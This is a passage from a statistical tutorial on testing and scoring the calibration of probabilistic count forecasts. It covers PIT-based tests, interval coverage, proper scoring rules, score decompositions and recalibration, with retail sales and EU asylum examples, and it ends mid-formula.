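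An analyst who ignored this would almost never reject a Poisson model. In the sales example, the gap is 0.132 on average. After 50 days, that is 4.6 standard deviations on the correct scale, but only 2.0 standard deviations on the scale for a known mean.

Kheifets and Velasco handle this with a parametric bootstrap. Their simplest statistic measures the gap between Ḡ(u) and u, either by its largest value (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov version) or by its average square (the Cramér–von Mises version). The correct critical value depends on the model and its parameters, so they compute it as follows:

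1. Fit the model to the data and compute the statistic.
2. Simulate a new series from the fitted model, with each simulated outcome influencing the next as the model specifies.
3. Refit the model to the simulated series and compute the statistic again.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times.
5. Reject the model if the original statistic is above the 95 percent quantile of the simulated ones.

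Refitting in the third step is essential, because it reproduces the extra closeness between forecasts and outcomes that estimation causes.

Kheifets and Velasco also test whether one outcome helps to predict the next PIT value. With G_t as the non-randomised function for period t, the statistic uses the sum over all periods of

G_t(u₁) G_{t−1}(u₂) − u₁u₂,

divided by √(n − 1). Under a correct model, each term averages zero for every u₁ and u₂. If high outcomes tend to follow high outcomes and the model ignores this, the terms no longer average zero, even if the PIT histogram is flat.

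They compared the statistics by simulating interest-rate decisions that depended on the previous month's decision, then testing a model that ignored this dependence. The table shows how often the Cramér–von Mises versions of the statistics rejected that model at the 5 percent level. The ranges cover four versions of the model, each with 100 months of data.

| Statistic | One random draw | Average of 25 draws | No random draws |
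|---|---|---|---|
| One period at a time | 3–5% | 7–12% | 9–13% |
| Pairs of neighbouring periods | 23–34% | 83–91% | 88–93% |

Leaving out the random draws more than doubled the power of the pair statistic. When the model was correct, the version without random draws rejected it between 5 and 8 percent of the time. In the real data from 1990 to 2006, this statistic rejected at the 1 percent level every model that left out past decisions, while the statistics for single periods mostly did not reject these models. These data had four categories, but the theory also covers counts without an upper limit, including Poisson regression.

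None of the tests could reliably distinguish a probit model from a logit model. Both are common regression models for categories, and they give very similar probabilities. The failure is due to the data as much as to the tests, and it would rarely matter for the forecasts.

### Why leave-one-out values depend on one another

An observation doesn't influence its own LOO forecast, but it still influences all the others. If sales happen to be high throughout the record, almost every LOO forecast is too high, which moves the PIT values back down. The PIT values therefore follow the uniform distribution more closely than independent values would, and a test that assumes independence rejects too rarely.

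Tesso and Vehtari show that the covariance between two LOO-PIT values shrinks at a rate of 1/n. The dependence is stronger in complex models because their forecasts can respond to more of the variation in the data. They conclude that the dependence becomes negligible when the effective number of parameters is small compared with n.

This conclusion is too optimistic for some tests. The covariance of each pair shrinks, but the number of pairs grows like n², so the effect on the whole curve may not disappear. In the Poisson model with one estimated mean, leaving out one day hardly changes the fit to a long record. The gap at zero therefore has less than half the standard deviation it would have with a known mean, however many days the analyst collects.

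To account for dependence, Tesso and Vehtari test many points separately and combine the results. Their test for discrete PIT values, PRIT-C, starts from the binomial distribution that Säilynoja and colleagues use for their band. For each chosen point z_i, let N_i be the number of PIT values at or below z_i, and let B be a binomial variable with n trials and probability z_i. The p-value at that point is

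p_i = 2 × min{Pr(B ≤ N_i), Pr(B ≥ N_i)}.

The test converts each p-value into t_i = tan((0.5 − p_i)π), takes the average T of all the t_i, and computes the overall p-value as

p = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π.

If p_i is uniform, t_i follows a Cauchy distribution, which has such heavy tails that one very small p-value can dominate the average. Dependence between the p-values then has little effect on the probability of an extreme average. For example, p-values of 0.01 and 0.60 become 31.8 and −0.3, which average 15.7 and give a combined p-value of 0.02. A p-value near 1 becomes a large negative number that can cancel the large positive number from a small p-value. A truncated version sets t_i to zero when p_i is 0.5 or more, and it always had slightly more power in the experiments.

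As in the work on bands, "discrete" here means PIT values obtained by ranking an observation among simulated draws. For count outcomes, Tesso and Vehtari randomise the PIT values within their steps. Importance weights also make rank-based LOO-PIT values nearly continuous, which violates PRIT-C's assumptions. Tesso and Vehtari therefore recommend a related test, POT-C, as the default for LOO forecasts. It compares each sorted PIT value with the beta distribution it should follow. A third test, PIET-C, combines the values 2 × min(u_i, 1 − u_i) and is suited to detecting errors in the tails.

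The table shows how often each test rejected an adequate model at the 5 percent level, based on 5,000 simulated data sets per setting. The correct rate is 5 percent. The data came from 50 groups with normally distributed outcomes, and the fitted model contained a flexible curve.

| Terms in the curve | Observations per group | PRIT-C | POT-C | PIET-C | Anderson–Darling | Kolmogorov–Smirnov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
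| 48 | 10 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.8% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 10 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 5.0% | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| 12 | 5 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 12 | 15 | 4.2% | 6.8% | 5.2% | 5.6% | 0.1% |

The last two columns show standard tests that assume independence. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test almost never rejected, even in the largest samples. PRIT-C also rejected far too rarely when the model was complex, because dependence makes the binomial p-values it combines too large. Only PIET-C's rejection rate stayed close to 5 percent throughout.

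To measure the power of their tests on counts, Tesso and Vehtari fitted a Poisson model with a separate mean for each group to negative binomial data from 50 groups of five observations. They also fitted a binomial model to data with extra variation. Their tests generally detected the overdispersion more often than existing methods that allow for dependence, but PIET-C lost this advantage in the binomial case, probably because of the random draws.

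An alternative that takes less computation is to calculate every PIT value from one random draw of the parameters from the full posterior, then apply an ordinary uniformity test. In the simulations above, this test rejected the adequate model between 4.4 and 6.0 percent of the time. It works because a random parameter draw does not fit the data as closely as the best estimate does. Tesso and Vehtari suggest starting with this test and turning to LOO forecasts only if the model passes. The result depends on the draw, so the advice about reporting randomised tests also applies here.

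### Serial dependence

Using the outcomes to fit the model makes tests reject too rarely, but dependence over time usually makes them reject too often. Randomised PIT values are independent for one-day-ahead forecasts that make full use of the past, but not for week-ahead forecasts, because one unexpected event can affect several overlapping forecasts. The values are also dependent when a forecaster issues the long-run distribution every day even though busy days tend to follow busy days.

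Weiß (2017), in *Goodness-of-Fit Testing for Count Time Series*, discusses tests of the long-run distribution for such series. One option is to test a single feature, such as the Poisson index of dispersion, which is the variance divided by the mean. It should be 1 for a Poisson distribution and is 3 in the sales example. For independent Poisson counts, the estimated index has a variance of about 2/n. If each unit of the current count survives to the next day with probability ρ and a Poisson number of new units arrives, the counts are still Poisson in the long run, but the variance becomes

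(2/n) × (1 + ρ²)/(1 − ρ²).

With ρ = 0.8, this is 4.6 times as large. An analyst who treated the days as independent would then reject the correct Poisson distribution about 36 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

If the model describes how counts develop over time, the analyst can find the right critical value by simulating whole series from it. For forecasts issued h days ahead, the analyst can also test only every h-th forecast. If these forecasts are correct, their PIT values are independent, because each forecast was issued after the previous one's outcome was known. This discards data, but the analyst can repeat the test for each of the h possible starting days and multiply the smallest p-value by h.

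### Too few events or too many forecasts

For products that rarely sell, even a badly wrong variance may be almost undetectable. Suppose a product's daily sales follow a negative binomial distribution with mean 0.04 and size 0.2, and the forecast is Poisson with the correct mean. The forecast probability of a day with no sales is 96.1 percent, and the true probability is 96.4 percent. Days with two or more sales are nearly five times as common as forecast, but they still average only 1.3 a year, compared with the forecast 0.3, and about a quarter of years would have none. No test can make up for this lack of events, so a large p-value from one year of data gives almost no information about the tail.

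Testing many similar products together makes a deviation easier to detect. Under the forecasts, 100 such products would have about 28 days in total with two or more sales over a year, but the actual total would be about 134. The analyst has to allow for events such as holidays, which make sales of different products on the same day dependent.

Forecasts with too much spread are often harder to detect than forecasts with too little. In Tesso and Vehtari's simulations with continuous outcomes, every test had limited power when the model's tails were too heavy, and the power of their own tests fell to zero. A shop that relied on such tests could overstock for years without getting a significant result.

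Large samples have the opposite problem. Suppose the forecast for daily sales is Poisson with mean 0.4, but actual sales are Poisson with mean 0.41, a difference of one unit in 100 days. This difference becomes significant in a simple test of the mean after about 15,000 forecasts, which a retailer with 1,000 independent products would collect in just over two weeks. With a million forecasts, the p-value would be practically zero, and a 95 percent confidence interval for the error in the mean would run from about 0.009 to 0.011 units a day. The retailer can use that interval, but not the p-value, to estimate what the error costs.

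## Measuring miscalibration with interval coverage and scoring rules

Analysts commonly measure the size of miscalibration with interval coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecast intervals, and with scoring rules, which assign each forecast a penalty based on the outcome. They have to adapt both for counts.

### Coverage when only some levels are attainable

Count intervals rarely contain exactly their nominal probability, so an analyst should compare the share of outcomes inside the intervals with the intervals' average probability under the forecasts, taken over all cases. For an interval from a to b, the forecast probability is F(b) − F(a − 1). The table makes this comparison for the Poisson forecast with mean 0.4 when sales follow the negative binomial distribution.

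| Nominal level | Interval | Stated probability | Share of outcomes inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 to 1 | 93.8% | 91.0% |
| 90% | 0 to 2 | 99.2% | 95.3% |
| 99% | 0 to 3 | 99.9% | 97.4% |

Judged by the stated probabilities, all three intervals are too narrow, whereas the nominal levels would show this only for the third.

Counting the outcomes outside the intervals makes the fault clearer. If p_i is the stated probability that outcome i falls inside its interval, the expected number outside is the sum of all 1 − p_i, with a standard deviation of √(sum of p_i(1 − p_i)) for independent cases. Over a year of daily forecasts, the Poisson forecast implies that sales will exceed two units on about 3 days, with a standard deviation of 1.7, but they exceed two units on about 17 days.

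Errors inside an interval can cancel. The forecast probability of zero sales is 13 percentage points too low and that of one sale is 16 points too high, so the probability of the interval from 0 to 1 is off by only 3 points.

Another option is to check one quantile at a time and count ties as one half. If q_i is the forecast quantile at level α, the coverage is

[number of cases with y_i < q_i + ½ × number of cases with y_i = q_i] / n.

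Counting each observation that equals the forecast quantile as half covered gives the coverage an analyst would get on average by tossing a coin for every tie. Even a correct forecast generally doesn't match the nominal level under this rule. Its expected coverage is the midpoint of the CDF's step at the quantile. For a correct Poisson forecast with mean 0.4, the 90 percent quantile is 1, and the expected coverage is 0.670 + 0.268/2, or 80.4 percent.

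The error is at most half the probability of the count at the quantile, so it is negligible for large counts. For small counts, the analyst can compare the result with the average midpoint instead of α. The analyst can also weight ties by (α − F(q − 1))/f(q) instead of one half, which makes the expected coverage exactly α. The observed coverage with this weight is the value of the non-randomised PIT curve Ḡ(u) at u = α.

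### Coverage of asylum forecasts

In *Distributional Forecasting of EU Asylum Applications with Dynamic Multivariate Count Models*, Zens and Bijak (2026) counted ties as one half. They forecast monthly asylum applications in each of the 27 EU countries, using data from January 2008 to February 2026. In their models, applications follow a Poisson distribution whose log mean changes randomly from month to month, partly through shocks that countries share. They fitted 57 versions to 113 months of data at a time, forecast up to six months ahead, and repeated this 100 times. The table gives the coverage of the best-scoring model for each country, averaged over the countries.

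| Forecast horizon | 1% | 5% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 2.2 | 5.7 | 10.0 | 49.0 | 90.4 | 94.8 | 98.7 |
| Three months | 2.2 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 47.6 | 93.4 | 96.8 | 98.7 |
| Six months | 1.9 | 3.3 | 5.4 | 50.6 | 95.0 | 97.0 | 99.0 |

Coverage for one-month-ahead forecasts was close to nominal, especially in the upper tail, which matters most for planning reception places. At longer horizons the forecasts became too wide. Six months ahead, 95 percent of outcomes fell below the 90 percent quantile. Zens and Bijak suspect that the variance in their models grows too quickly with the horizon.

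The averages may be slightly too favorable, because Zens and Bijak chose each country's model by its score on the same 100 forecasts. One-month coverage at the 90 percent level ranged from 85 percent in Czechia to 97 percent in Denmark. With 100 independent forecasts, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so chance could explain most of this spread.

Hungary had the largest deviations in the lower tail, with coverage of 11.0, 14.0 and 21.5 percent at the 1, 5 and 10 percent levels. Zens and Bijak attribute these deviations to political decisions that changed the number of applications, and note that low quantiles often fall on counts with high probability. Counting ties as one half can produce such figures even when the forecast is correct. If a correct forecast gives zero a probability of 22 percent, its 1 percent quantile is zero and its expected coverage at that level is 11 percent.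 The Hungarian figures alone are therefore weak evidence of a bad forecast.

### Three scores for counts

Coverage checks a forecast at a few points, whereas a score can assess the whole distribution. In the table, lower scores are better. The forecast f has mean μ and variance σ², and 1(y ≤ k) is 1 if the outcome y is k or less and 0 otherwise. The last column gives the expected loss, which is the average extra penalty for issuing f when the true distribution is g. The true distribution has CDF G, mean μ_g and variance σ_g².

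| Score | Penalty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | −log f(y) | sum over k of g(k) log[g(k)/f(k)] |
| Ranked probability | sum over k of [F(k) − 1(y ≤ k)]² | sum over k of [F(k) − G(k)]² |
| Dawid–Sebastiani | (y − μ)²/σ² + log σ² | [σ_g² + (μ_g − μ)²]/σ² − 1 + log(σ²/σ_g²) |

A score is proper if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one. Gneiting and Raftery (2004) explain in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that strictly proper scores encourage forecasters to be honest.

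Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, proves which scores have these properties. For the ranked probability score, the proof takes one line. Since y ≤ k happens with probability G(k), the expected penalty at k is

F(k)² − 2F(k)G(k) + G(k) = [F(k) − G(k)]² + G(k)[1 − G(k)].

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only if F(k) = G(k). The ranked probability score is therefore strictly proper for forecasts with a finite mean, and so is the logarithmic score.

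The Dawid–Sebastiani score is proper but not strictly proper, because any forecast with the right mean and variance gets the best expected score. In the sales example, suppose the forecast is a mixture that is zero with probability 5/6 and otherwise follows a Poisson distribution with mean 2.4. Its mean is 0.4 and its variance is 1.2, the same as the true distribution's, so it gets the same expected score. But it gives exactly one sale a probability of 3.6 percent, when the true probability is 10.7 percent.

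An improper score can rank forecasts in the wrong order. Lindgren's example is (y − μ)² + σ², which penalises both error and uncertainty. In the sales example, its expected value is 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6 for the Poisson forecast and 1.2 + 1.2 = 2.4 for the true distribution, so understating the variance improves the score.

### The log of a probability and the log of a density

For continuous outcomes, the logarithmic score uses the forecast density at y instead of a probability, as *Weighted-Average Least Squares for Negative Binomial Regression* (2024) notes. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable. A density is a probability per unit of the outcome, so unlike a probability, it depends on the units and can exceed 1.

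Suppose an analyst compares the Poisson forecast with a normal forecast that has the same mean and variance. On a day without sales, the Poisson forecast scores −log 0.670 = 0.40. The normal density at zero is 0.516, so the normal forecast scores 0.66. If the analyst measures sales in dozens, the normal density becomes 12 times as large and the normal score falls to −1.82, while the Poisson score stays the same.

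A forecaster could also exploit the difference by replacing each Poisson probability with a narrow normal curve around the same whole number, with standard deviation 0.01. The forecast is practically the same, but the density at zero becomes 26.7 and the score becomes −3.29. Making the curves narrower would improve the score without limit.

The analyst can make the comparison fair by converting the continuous forecast into a PMF. One way is to assign each positive count k the probability between k − ½ and k + ½, and to assign zero all the probability below ½. The normal forecast then gives zero a probability of 0.563 and scores 0.57. Software may not do this conversion automatically. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* warned that the package's logarithmic score did not work for integer forecasts because the code needed a density.

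The ranked probability score doesn't have this problem because it compares CDFs. Its general form, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), is the integral of [F(x) − 1(y ≤ x)]² over all real x. For a count forecast, this integral equals the sum in the table.

### Scoring the sales example

The next table gives the scores of the Poisson forecast and the true negative binomial distribution on days with different sales.

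| Sales | Logarithmic, Poisson | Logarithmic, negative binomial | Ranked probability, Poisson | Ranked probability, negative binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1.32 | 2.23 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 2.93 | 3.15 | 1.33 | 1.48 |
| 4 | 7.24 | 4.50 | 3.31 | 3.33 |
| 10 | 24.67 | 7.65 | 9.31 | 9.25 |
| Long-run average | 0.989 | 0.772 | 0.371 | 0.350 |

Both scores rank the true distribution first on average, but for different reasons. The expected ranked probability loss is 0.021, of which 0.0175 comes from the gap between F(0) and G(0), the forecast and true probabilities of zero. The gaps at three and above together contribute only 0.001. On a day with four sales, the wrong forecast gets a slightly better ranked probability score, because the true distribution puts more probability on zero, which is far from four.

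The expected logarithmic loss is 0.218. Days with four or more sales contribute 0.158 of it, although they make up 2.6 percent of days. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability of the observed count, and the Poisson forecast assigns almost no probability to large counts. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* calls the ranked probability score an attractive alternative because it is less sensitive to extreme observations.

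To compare two forecasts, Lindgren recommends taking the difference between their scores on each day and estimating the standard error from those differences. If the days are independent, the expected difference reaches two standard errors after about 75 days with the ranked probability score. With the logarithmic score it takes about 140 days, even though the loss is larger, because so much of that loss comes from a few rare days.

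### Choosing a score

The right score depends on which errors matter to the user. A shop that mainly needs good probabilities for zero, one and two sales can use the ranked probability score. This score is in units of the product and penalises probability more the further it lies from the outcome. The logarithmic score is more suitable if the main concern is unexpectedly large counts.

If a decision depends on one quantile, the analyst can score that quantile directly. At level α, the pinball loss of a quantile q is α(y − q) if the observed count y is at least q, and (1 − α)(q − y) otherwise. At the 99 percent level, each unit of unmet demand adds 99 times as much loss as each unsold unit. The Poisson forecast's 99 percent quantile of 2 has an expected loss of 0.129, against 0.069 for the true quantile of 5. At the 90 and 95 percent levels, the two distributions have the same quantiles, so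 the pinball loss can't distinguish them.

The results of real comparisons also depend on the score. For Hungary, the model with the best ranked probability score in Zens and Bijak's study included no shocks shared with other countries, while the one with the best logarithmic score included four sources of shared shocks. Averaged over all countries, the best models reduced the ranked probability score by about 10 percent relative to a simple benchmark, and the pinball loss at the 95 percent level by about 25 percent. An agency that looked only at the ranked probability score would underestimate how much the better models help it prepare for surges.

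### Splitting a score into three parts

A poor average score can come from miscalibration, from a lack of information about individual cases, or from outcomes that are hard to predict. To separate these, an analyst calculates two more averages on the same outcomes: the score of a recalibrated version of the forecasts, and the score of the overall distribution of outcomes issued every time. Then

average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty,

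where

- miscalibration is the original score minus the recalibrated score;
- discrimination is the score of the overall distribution minus the recalibrated score;
- uncertainty is the score of the overall distribution.

In the running example, recalibration turns the Poisson forecast into the negative binomial one. The Poisson forecast's ranked probability score of 0.371 splits into a miscalibration of 0.021, a discrimination of zero and an uncertainty of 0.350. Discrimination is zero because the forecast never changes.

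The split depends on how the analyst recalibrates. An example is the shop with equal numbers of quiet and busy days, where mean sales are 0.1 on quiet days and 0.7 on busy days.

| Forecaster | Average score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the kind of day | 0.256 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.304 |
| Issues the overall distribution | 0.304 | 0 | 0 | 0.304 |
| Confuses the two kinds, any recalibration allowed | 0.447 | 0.191 | 0.048 | 0.304 |
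| Confuses the two kinds, order of forecasts must stay the same | 0.447 | 0.143 | 0 | 0.304 |

The last two rows concern the same forecasts. If recalibration can replace each forecast with the true distribution for those days, it swaps the two forecasts, and the forecaster gets credit for telling the days apart. If recalibration must keep the higher forecast at least as high as the lower one, the best option is to replace both with the overall distribution, and the forecaster gets no credit for telling the days apart.

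Allowing any recalibration measures departures from auto-calibration. This approach is ideal in theory but usually fails in practice, because if every forecast is different, each recalibrated forecast is the outcome for that case. Its score is then zero, so the whole average score of the original forecasts counts as miscalibration. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, compared this split with four others on one-day-ahead rain forecasts for Frankfurt Airport, which had an average score of 0.75.

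| Basis of the split | Miscalibration |
|---|---|
| Auto-calibration | 0.75 |
| Isotonic calibration | 0.34 |
| Quantile calibration | 0.18 |
| Threshold calibration | 0.16 |
| Hersbach's method, related to the PIT histogram | 0.08 |

Arnold and colleagues recommend the isotonic version, which they introduced. It finds the recalibrated distributions with the lowest average score, subject to the ordering rule from the shop example. One forecast counts as higher than another if, for every k, it gives an equal or lower probability to a count of k or fewer. Isotonic calibration is weaker than auto-calibration but implies threshold and quantile calibration, so its miscalibration term is at least as large as the term for either of those two. Hersbach's method can produce a negative discrimination term, and its miscalibration term can be zero even when the PIT values aren't uniform.

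The isotonic version suits Poisson forecasts well, because a forecast with a larger mean is always the higher of the two. Forecasts that also differ in shape may have CDFs that cross, and then the rule doesn't constrain them. If few forecasts are comparable, the recalibrated distributions again come close to the outcomes.

The six wrong forecasts that passed nearly every calibration check have an average ranked probability score of 0.400, but their miscalibration and discrimination depend on the type of calibration used. With auto-calibration, miscalibration is 0.033 and discrimination is 0.078. With threshold calibration, miscalibration is zero and discrimination is 0.044.

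Recalibrating on the same outcomes also makes the miscalibration term positive by chance. In the sales example, even the true distribution would have an average measured miscalibration of 0.35/n after n days. After 100 days this would be 0.0035, a sixth of the Poisson forecast's true miscalibration.

A low miscalibration term isn't a reason to prefer a forecast if its discrimination has also fallen. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, examined a correction method for image classifiers that an earlier study had ranked first by calibration error. On one data set, the method reduced miscalibration from 0.063 to 0.009, on a scale where the uncertainty term is 9, but worsened the overall score from 0.781 to 1.832 because discrimination fell. When the score was split using a stronger version of calibration, most of the method's disadvantage against a similar method appeared as miscalibration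 rather than lower discrimination.

### Absolute error and slow-selling products

Retailers often score only a point forecast, using the mean absolute error. The median minimises this error, and for a slow-selling product the median is zero. Under a Poisson distribution, the median is zero for any mean up to 0.69. In Kolassa's examples, which have means of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05, the best forecast by absolute error is always zero.

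In the sales example, the expected absolute error is 0.40 for a forecast of zero and 0.64 for a forecast of the correct mean, 0.4. A retailer who chose forecasts by this measure would predict no sales for a product that sells about 146 units a year. Dividing the error by a constant doesn't change this, so a forecast of zero also scores best on the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides the error by the average error of a simple method on past data, and on the weighted mean absolute percentage error (wMAPE), which divides total error by total sales. Kolassa calls such measures "inherently unsuitable for count data".

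Lindgren points out that many applications calculate the absolute error of the forecast mean instead of the median, and considers this unlikely to be a major problem because the two are often close. This reasoning does not apply to slow sellers, whose forecast means and medians are not close.

Kolassa recommends squared error for point forecasts because the mean minimises it, and advises anyone who must report absolute error to report the bias too. Forecasting a full distribution is better still. When a forecast puts all its probability on one value, its ranked probability score equals its absolute error. Putting all the probability on zero therefore scores 0.400 on average, which is worse than the Poisson forecast's 0.371 and the true distribution's 0.350.

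### The retail study

Kolassa compared forecasts up to 100 days ahead for two European retailers, and negative binomial regression did better than Poisson regression. The comparison also included a much simpler method, which uses the distribution of past sales on the same weekday as the forecast.

Kolassa calculated randomised PIT values, examined them for all series together, and tested them for uniformity within each series. The simple weekday record did about as well as the negative binomial regression, even though it ignored prices and Christmas.

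The tie between the weekday record and the regression concerns only calibration. Past frequencies are close to calibrated whenever the future resembles the past, and PIT values do not measure how well a method predicts which days will be busy. If the regression correctly anticipated the effect of a price cut, its advantage would appear in the discrimination term of a score. But a ranking by scores alone would not reveal that all the methods underestimated high sales, because it only compares the forecasts with each other. A retailer choosing between such methods therefore needs both PIT values and scores.

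## Correcting miscalibrated count forecasts

In Kolassa's retail study, even the best methods gave high sales too little probability. A forecaster who finds a fault like this can repair the model, or keep it and adjust its forecasts.

### Repairing the model

The checks usually suggest which repair to try first.

| What the checks show | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros and large counts both occur more often than forecast | Overdispersion | Negative binomial instead of Poisson |
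| Zeros are still wrong under a negative binomial, in total or in a reliability diagram | A separate source of zeros | Zero-inflated or hurdle model |
| PIT values run low in some months and high in others | Drift | Parameters re-estimated from recent data |

For overdispersed counts, solving the variance formula v = μ + μ²/s for the size s gives a quick estimate, s = μ²/(v − μ). In the sales example this is 0.4²/(1.2 − 0.4) = 0.2, the true value. This correction needs little data. In large samples, estimating the two parameters from n days adds about 1/n to the expected logarithmic loss, or 0.01 for 100 days, while using the Poisson forecast adds 0.218. If the extra variance has a known cause, such as promotions, adding that cause as a predictor is even better because it makes the forecasts sharper.

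The choice between the two models for zeros depends partly on whether the forecasts predict too few zeros or too many. A zero-inflated model can only add zeros to the negative binomial distribution, while a hurdle model can also remove them. In either model, the probability of a zero should depend on predictors if the forecasts match the total number of zeros but the reliability diagram shows miscalibration, as with the cockroach traps.

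Drift is easy to miss in a histogram of all cases. Suppose the forecast is Poisson with mean 0.4 all year, while sales are Poisson with mean 0.2 in the first half and 0.6 in the second. The PIT values average 0.42 in the first half and 0.57 in the second, but almost exactly 0.5 over the year. Plotting monthly averages would reveal the change. The remedy is to re-estimate the parameters from a moving window of recent days. A shorter window follows changes more quickly but gives less precise estimates. If daily sales have mean 0.4 and variance 1.2, a mean estimated from 28 days has a standard error of 0.21, compared with 0.08 for one estimated from 182 days.

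### When to change the issued forecasts instead

Repairing the model is usually better when data are scarce, because a distribution with two or three parameters can assign probabilities to counts that have not occurred yet. It is also better when the fault depends on a predictor, because recalibration, which adjusts the forecasts after the model has produced them, usually uses only the forecasts and the outcomes. If the model gives a holiday and an ordinary Tuesday the same forecast, such recalibration will give them the same corrected forecast.

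Recalibration is more attractive when the forecaster can't change the model, for example because a supplier or an expert provides the forecasts, or when refitting takes too long. It also suits a fault that remains after sensible repairs to the model and recurs in many series. For example, if a retailer's negative binomial forecasts for 1,000 products all understate the probability of high sales, the retailer can learn one correction from all the products.

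### Quantile recalibration

The most widely used method comes from machine learning. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, start from a model that has already been fitted and learn the function

T(u) = Pr(F(Y) ≤ u)

from past forecasts and outcomes. They then issue T(F(k)) in place of F(k). If only 80 of 100 outcomes fell at or below their forecast's 95 percent quantile, for example, then T(0.95) = 0.80, and the method relabels that quantile as the 80 percent quantile.

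For continuous outcomes this gives probabilistic calibration. If T is continuous and strictly increasing, the new PIT value is T(F(Y)), and

Pr(T(F(Y)) ≤ u) = Pr(F(Y) ≤ T⁻¹(u)) = T(T⁻¹(u)) = u.

In practice the analyst must estimate T. For each observed PIT value, Kuleshov and colleagues compute the share of PIT values at or below it, then fit an increasing curve to these shares. The guarantee therefore holds only for large samples, and it assumes the cases are independent and come from the same distribution.

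They tried the method on daily sales of a grocery chain's best-selling item in four stores. A neural network's 90 percent intervals missed most of the outcomes, while the recalibrated intervals contained about 90 percent of them. In a simulation, a shop that ordered stock using the recalibrated forecasts earned $61,690, compared with $60,894 and $60,082 using two other methods of quantifying uncertainty. They did not report what the shop would have earned with the original forecasts. The method treats sales as continuous, which does the least harm for a best-seller, so the test is weak evidence of how well the method works for slow sellers.

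### The damage to correct count forecasts

Suppose a shop forecasts two products equally often. Its forecasts are Poisson with mean 0.4 for the slower product and mean 1 for the faster one, and both are correct. A good correction method would leave both forecasts unchanged.

For a correct count forecast, however, Pr(F(Y) ≤ u) is at most u and usually less, so T is not the identity. The slower product's forecast has F(0) = 0.670. Its own F(Y) is at or below 0.670 on days without sales, which are 67.0 percent of days. The faster product's F(Y) is at or below 0.670 only on days without sales too, because its next step ends at 0.736, and these are 36.8 percent of its days. Therefore

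T(0.670) = (0.670 + 0.368)/2 = 0.519.

The faster product has F(0) = 0.368. The slower product's F(Y) is never that low, so

T(0.368) = (0 + 0.368)/2 = 0.184.

These are the new probabilities of no sales. The table shows the full effect.

| Sales | Slower product, correct | Slower product, after recalibration | Faster product, correct | Faster product, after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.670 | 0.519 | 0.368 | 0.184 |
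| 1 | 0.268 | 0.410 | 0.368 | 0.519 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.057 | 0.184 | 0.092 |
| 3 or more | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.080 | 0.205 |
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.37 |

The forecasts now overstate total sales by about 40 percent. Their expected ranked probability loss is 0.037, more than the 0.021 caused by the Poisson forecast's wrong variance in the running example. More data would not help, because these numbers already use the exact T.

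An analyst could easily overlook the problem by testing the method on a forecast that never changes. In that case

T(F(k)) = Pr(F(Y) ≤ F(k)) = Pr(Y ≤ k),

which is the true CDF. In the running example, the method would turn the Poisson forecast into exactly the right negative binomial distribution. The damage appears only when forecasts differ, because T then mixes the steps of one forecast with those of another.

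### Learning the map from the whole step

The analyst can remove this fault by learning T from randomised PIT values, which are uniform for correct forecasts. T(u) then equals u, so the method leaves both products' forecasts unchanged. *Calibrated Multivariate Regression with Localized PIT Mappings* (2024) defines its recalibration map this way. The non-randomised curve Ḡ(u) estimates the same T with less noise, so it is the better choice here.

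The new probability of a count k is T(F(k)) − T(F(k − 1)), which is the old probability multiplied by the average height of the PIT histogram over the step for k. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics* (2021) describes its correction as the original forecast weighted by the PIT density. In the running example, the density on the step for zero is 1.20, and multiplying the old probability of 0.670 by this density gives the correct probability of 0.803.

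When forecasts are wrong and also vary, the result is still only approximately calibrated. Write the randomised PIT value of the original forecast as

u = F(Y − 1) + V f(Y),

where V is uniform between 0 and 1. By the argument for continuous outcomes, T(u) is uniform. But the recalibrated forecast has its own steps, and its randomised PIT value is

u* = T(F(Y − 1)) + V [T(F(Y)) − T(F(Y − 1))].

As V goes from 0 to 1, T(u) follows the curve T across the step, while u* follows the straight line between the same two endpoints. They agree for every V only if T is linear across the step. Otherwise, u* is generally not uniform. If the same forecast is issued every time, T is always linear across each step because the PIT density is constant there. With several different forecasts, T can bend where one forecast's step ends, which may be in the middle of another forecast's step.

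If the slower product's sales follow the negative binomial distribution of the running example and the faster product's Poisson forecast is correct, T bends at 0.670, inside the faster product's step for one sale, which runs from 0.368 to 0.736. Recalibration reduces the largest gap between the PIT curve and the diagonal from 0.066 to 0.010. This would be good enough for most purposes, and the error shrinks further as counts grow and the steps get narrower.

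A more serious problem is that both products share one recalibration map. It raises the slower product's probability of no sales from 0.670 to 0.737, about halfway to the true 0.803. It also raises the faster product's probability from 0.368 to 0.404, although 0.368 was already correct. The PIT histogram of all cases looks nearly flat because the remaining errors offset each other.

*Model-Free Local Recalibration of Neural Networks* (2024) found the same weakness with continuous outcomes. After quantile recalibration, about 95 percent of outcomes fell inside the 95 percent intervals overall, but not among cases with particular inputs or forecasts. One remedy is to learn a separate map for each product or range of forecast means. Another is to learn a map for each new forecast from the most similar past cases. Both remedies leave fewer cases from which to learn each map.

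### A map with two parameters

With few past cases, an estimate of T that can take any shape is noisy. A smoother option is the CDF of a beta distribution, B, which has two parameters, a and b, and can be U-shaped, hump-shaped or sloping in its density. The new forecast is

F*(k) = B(F(k); a, b),

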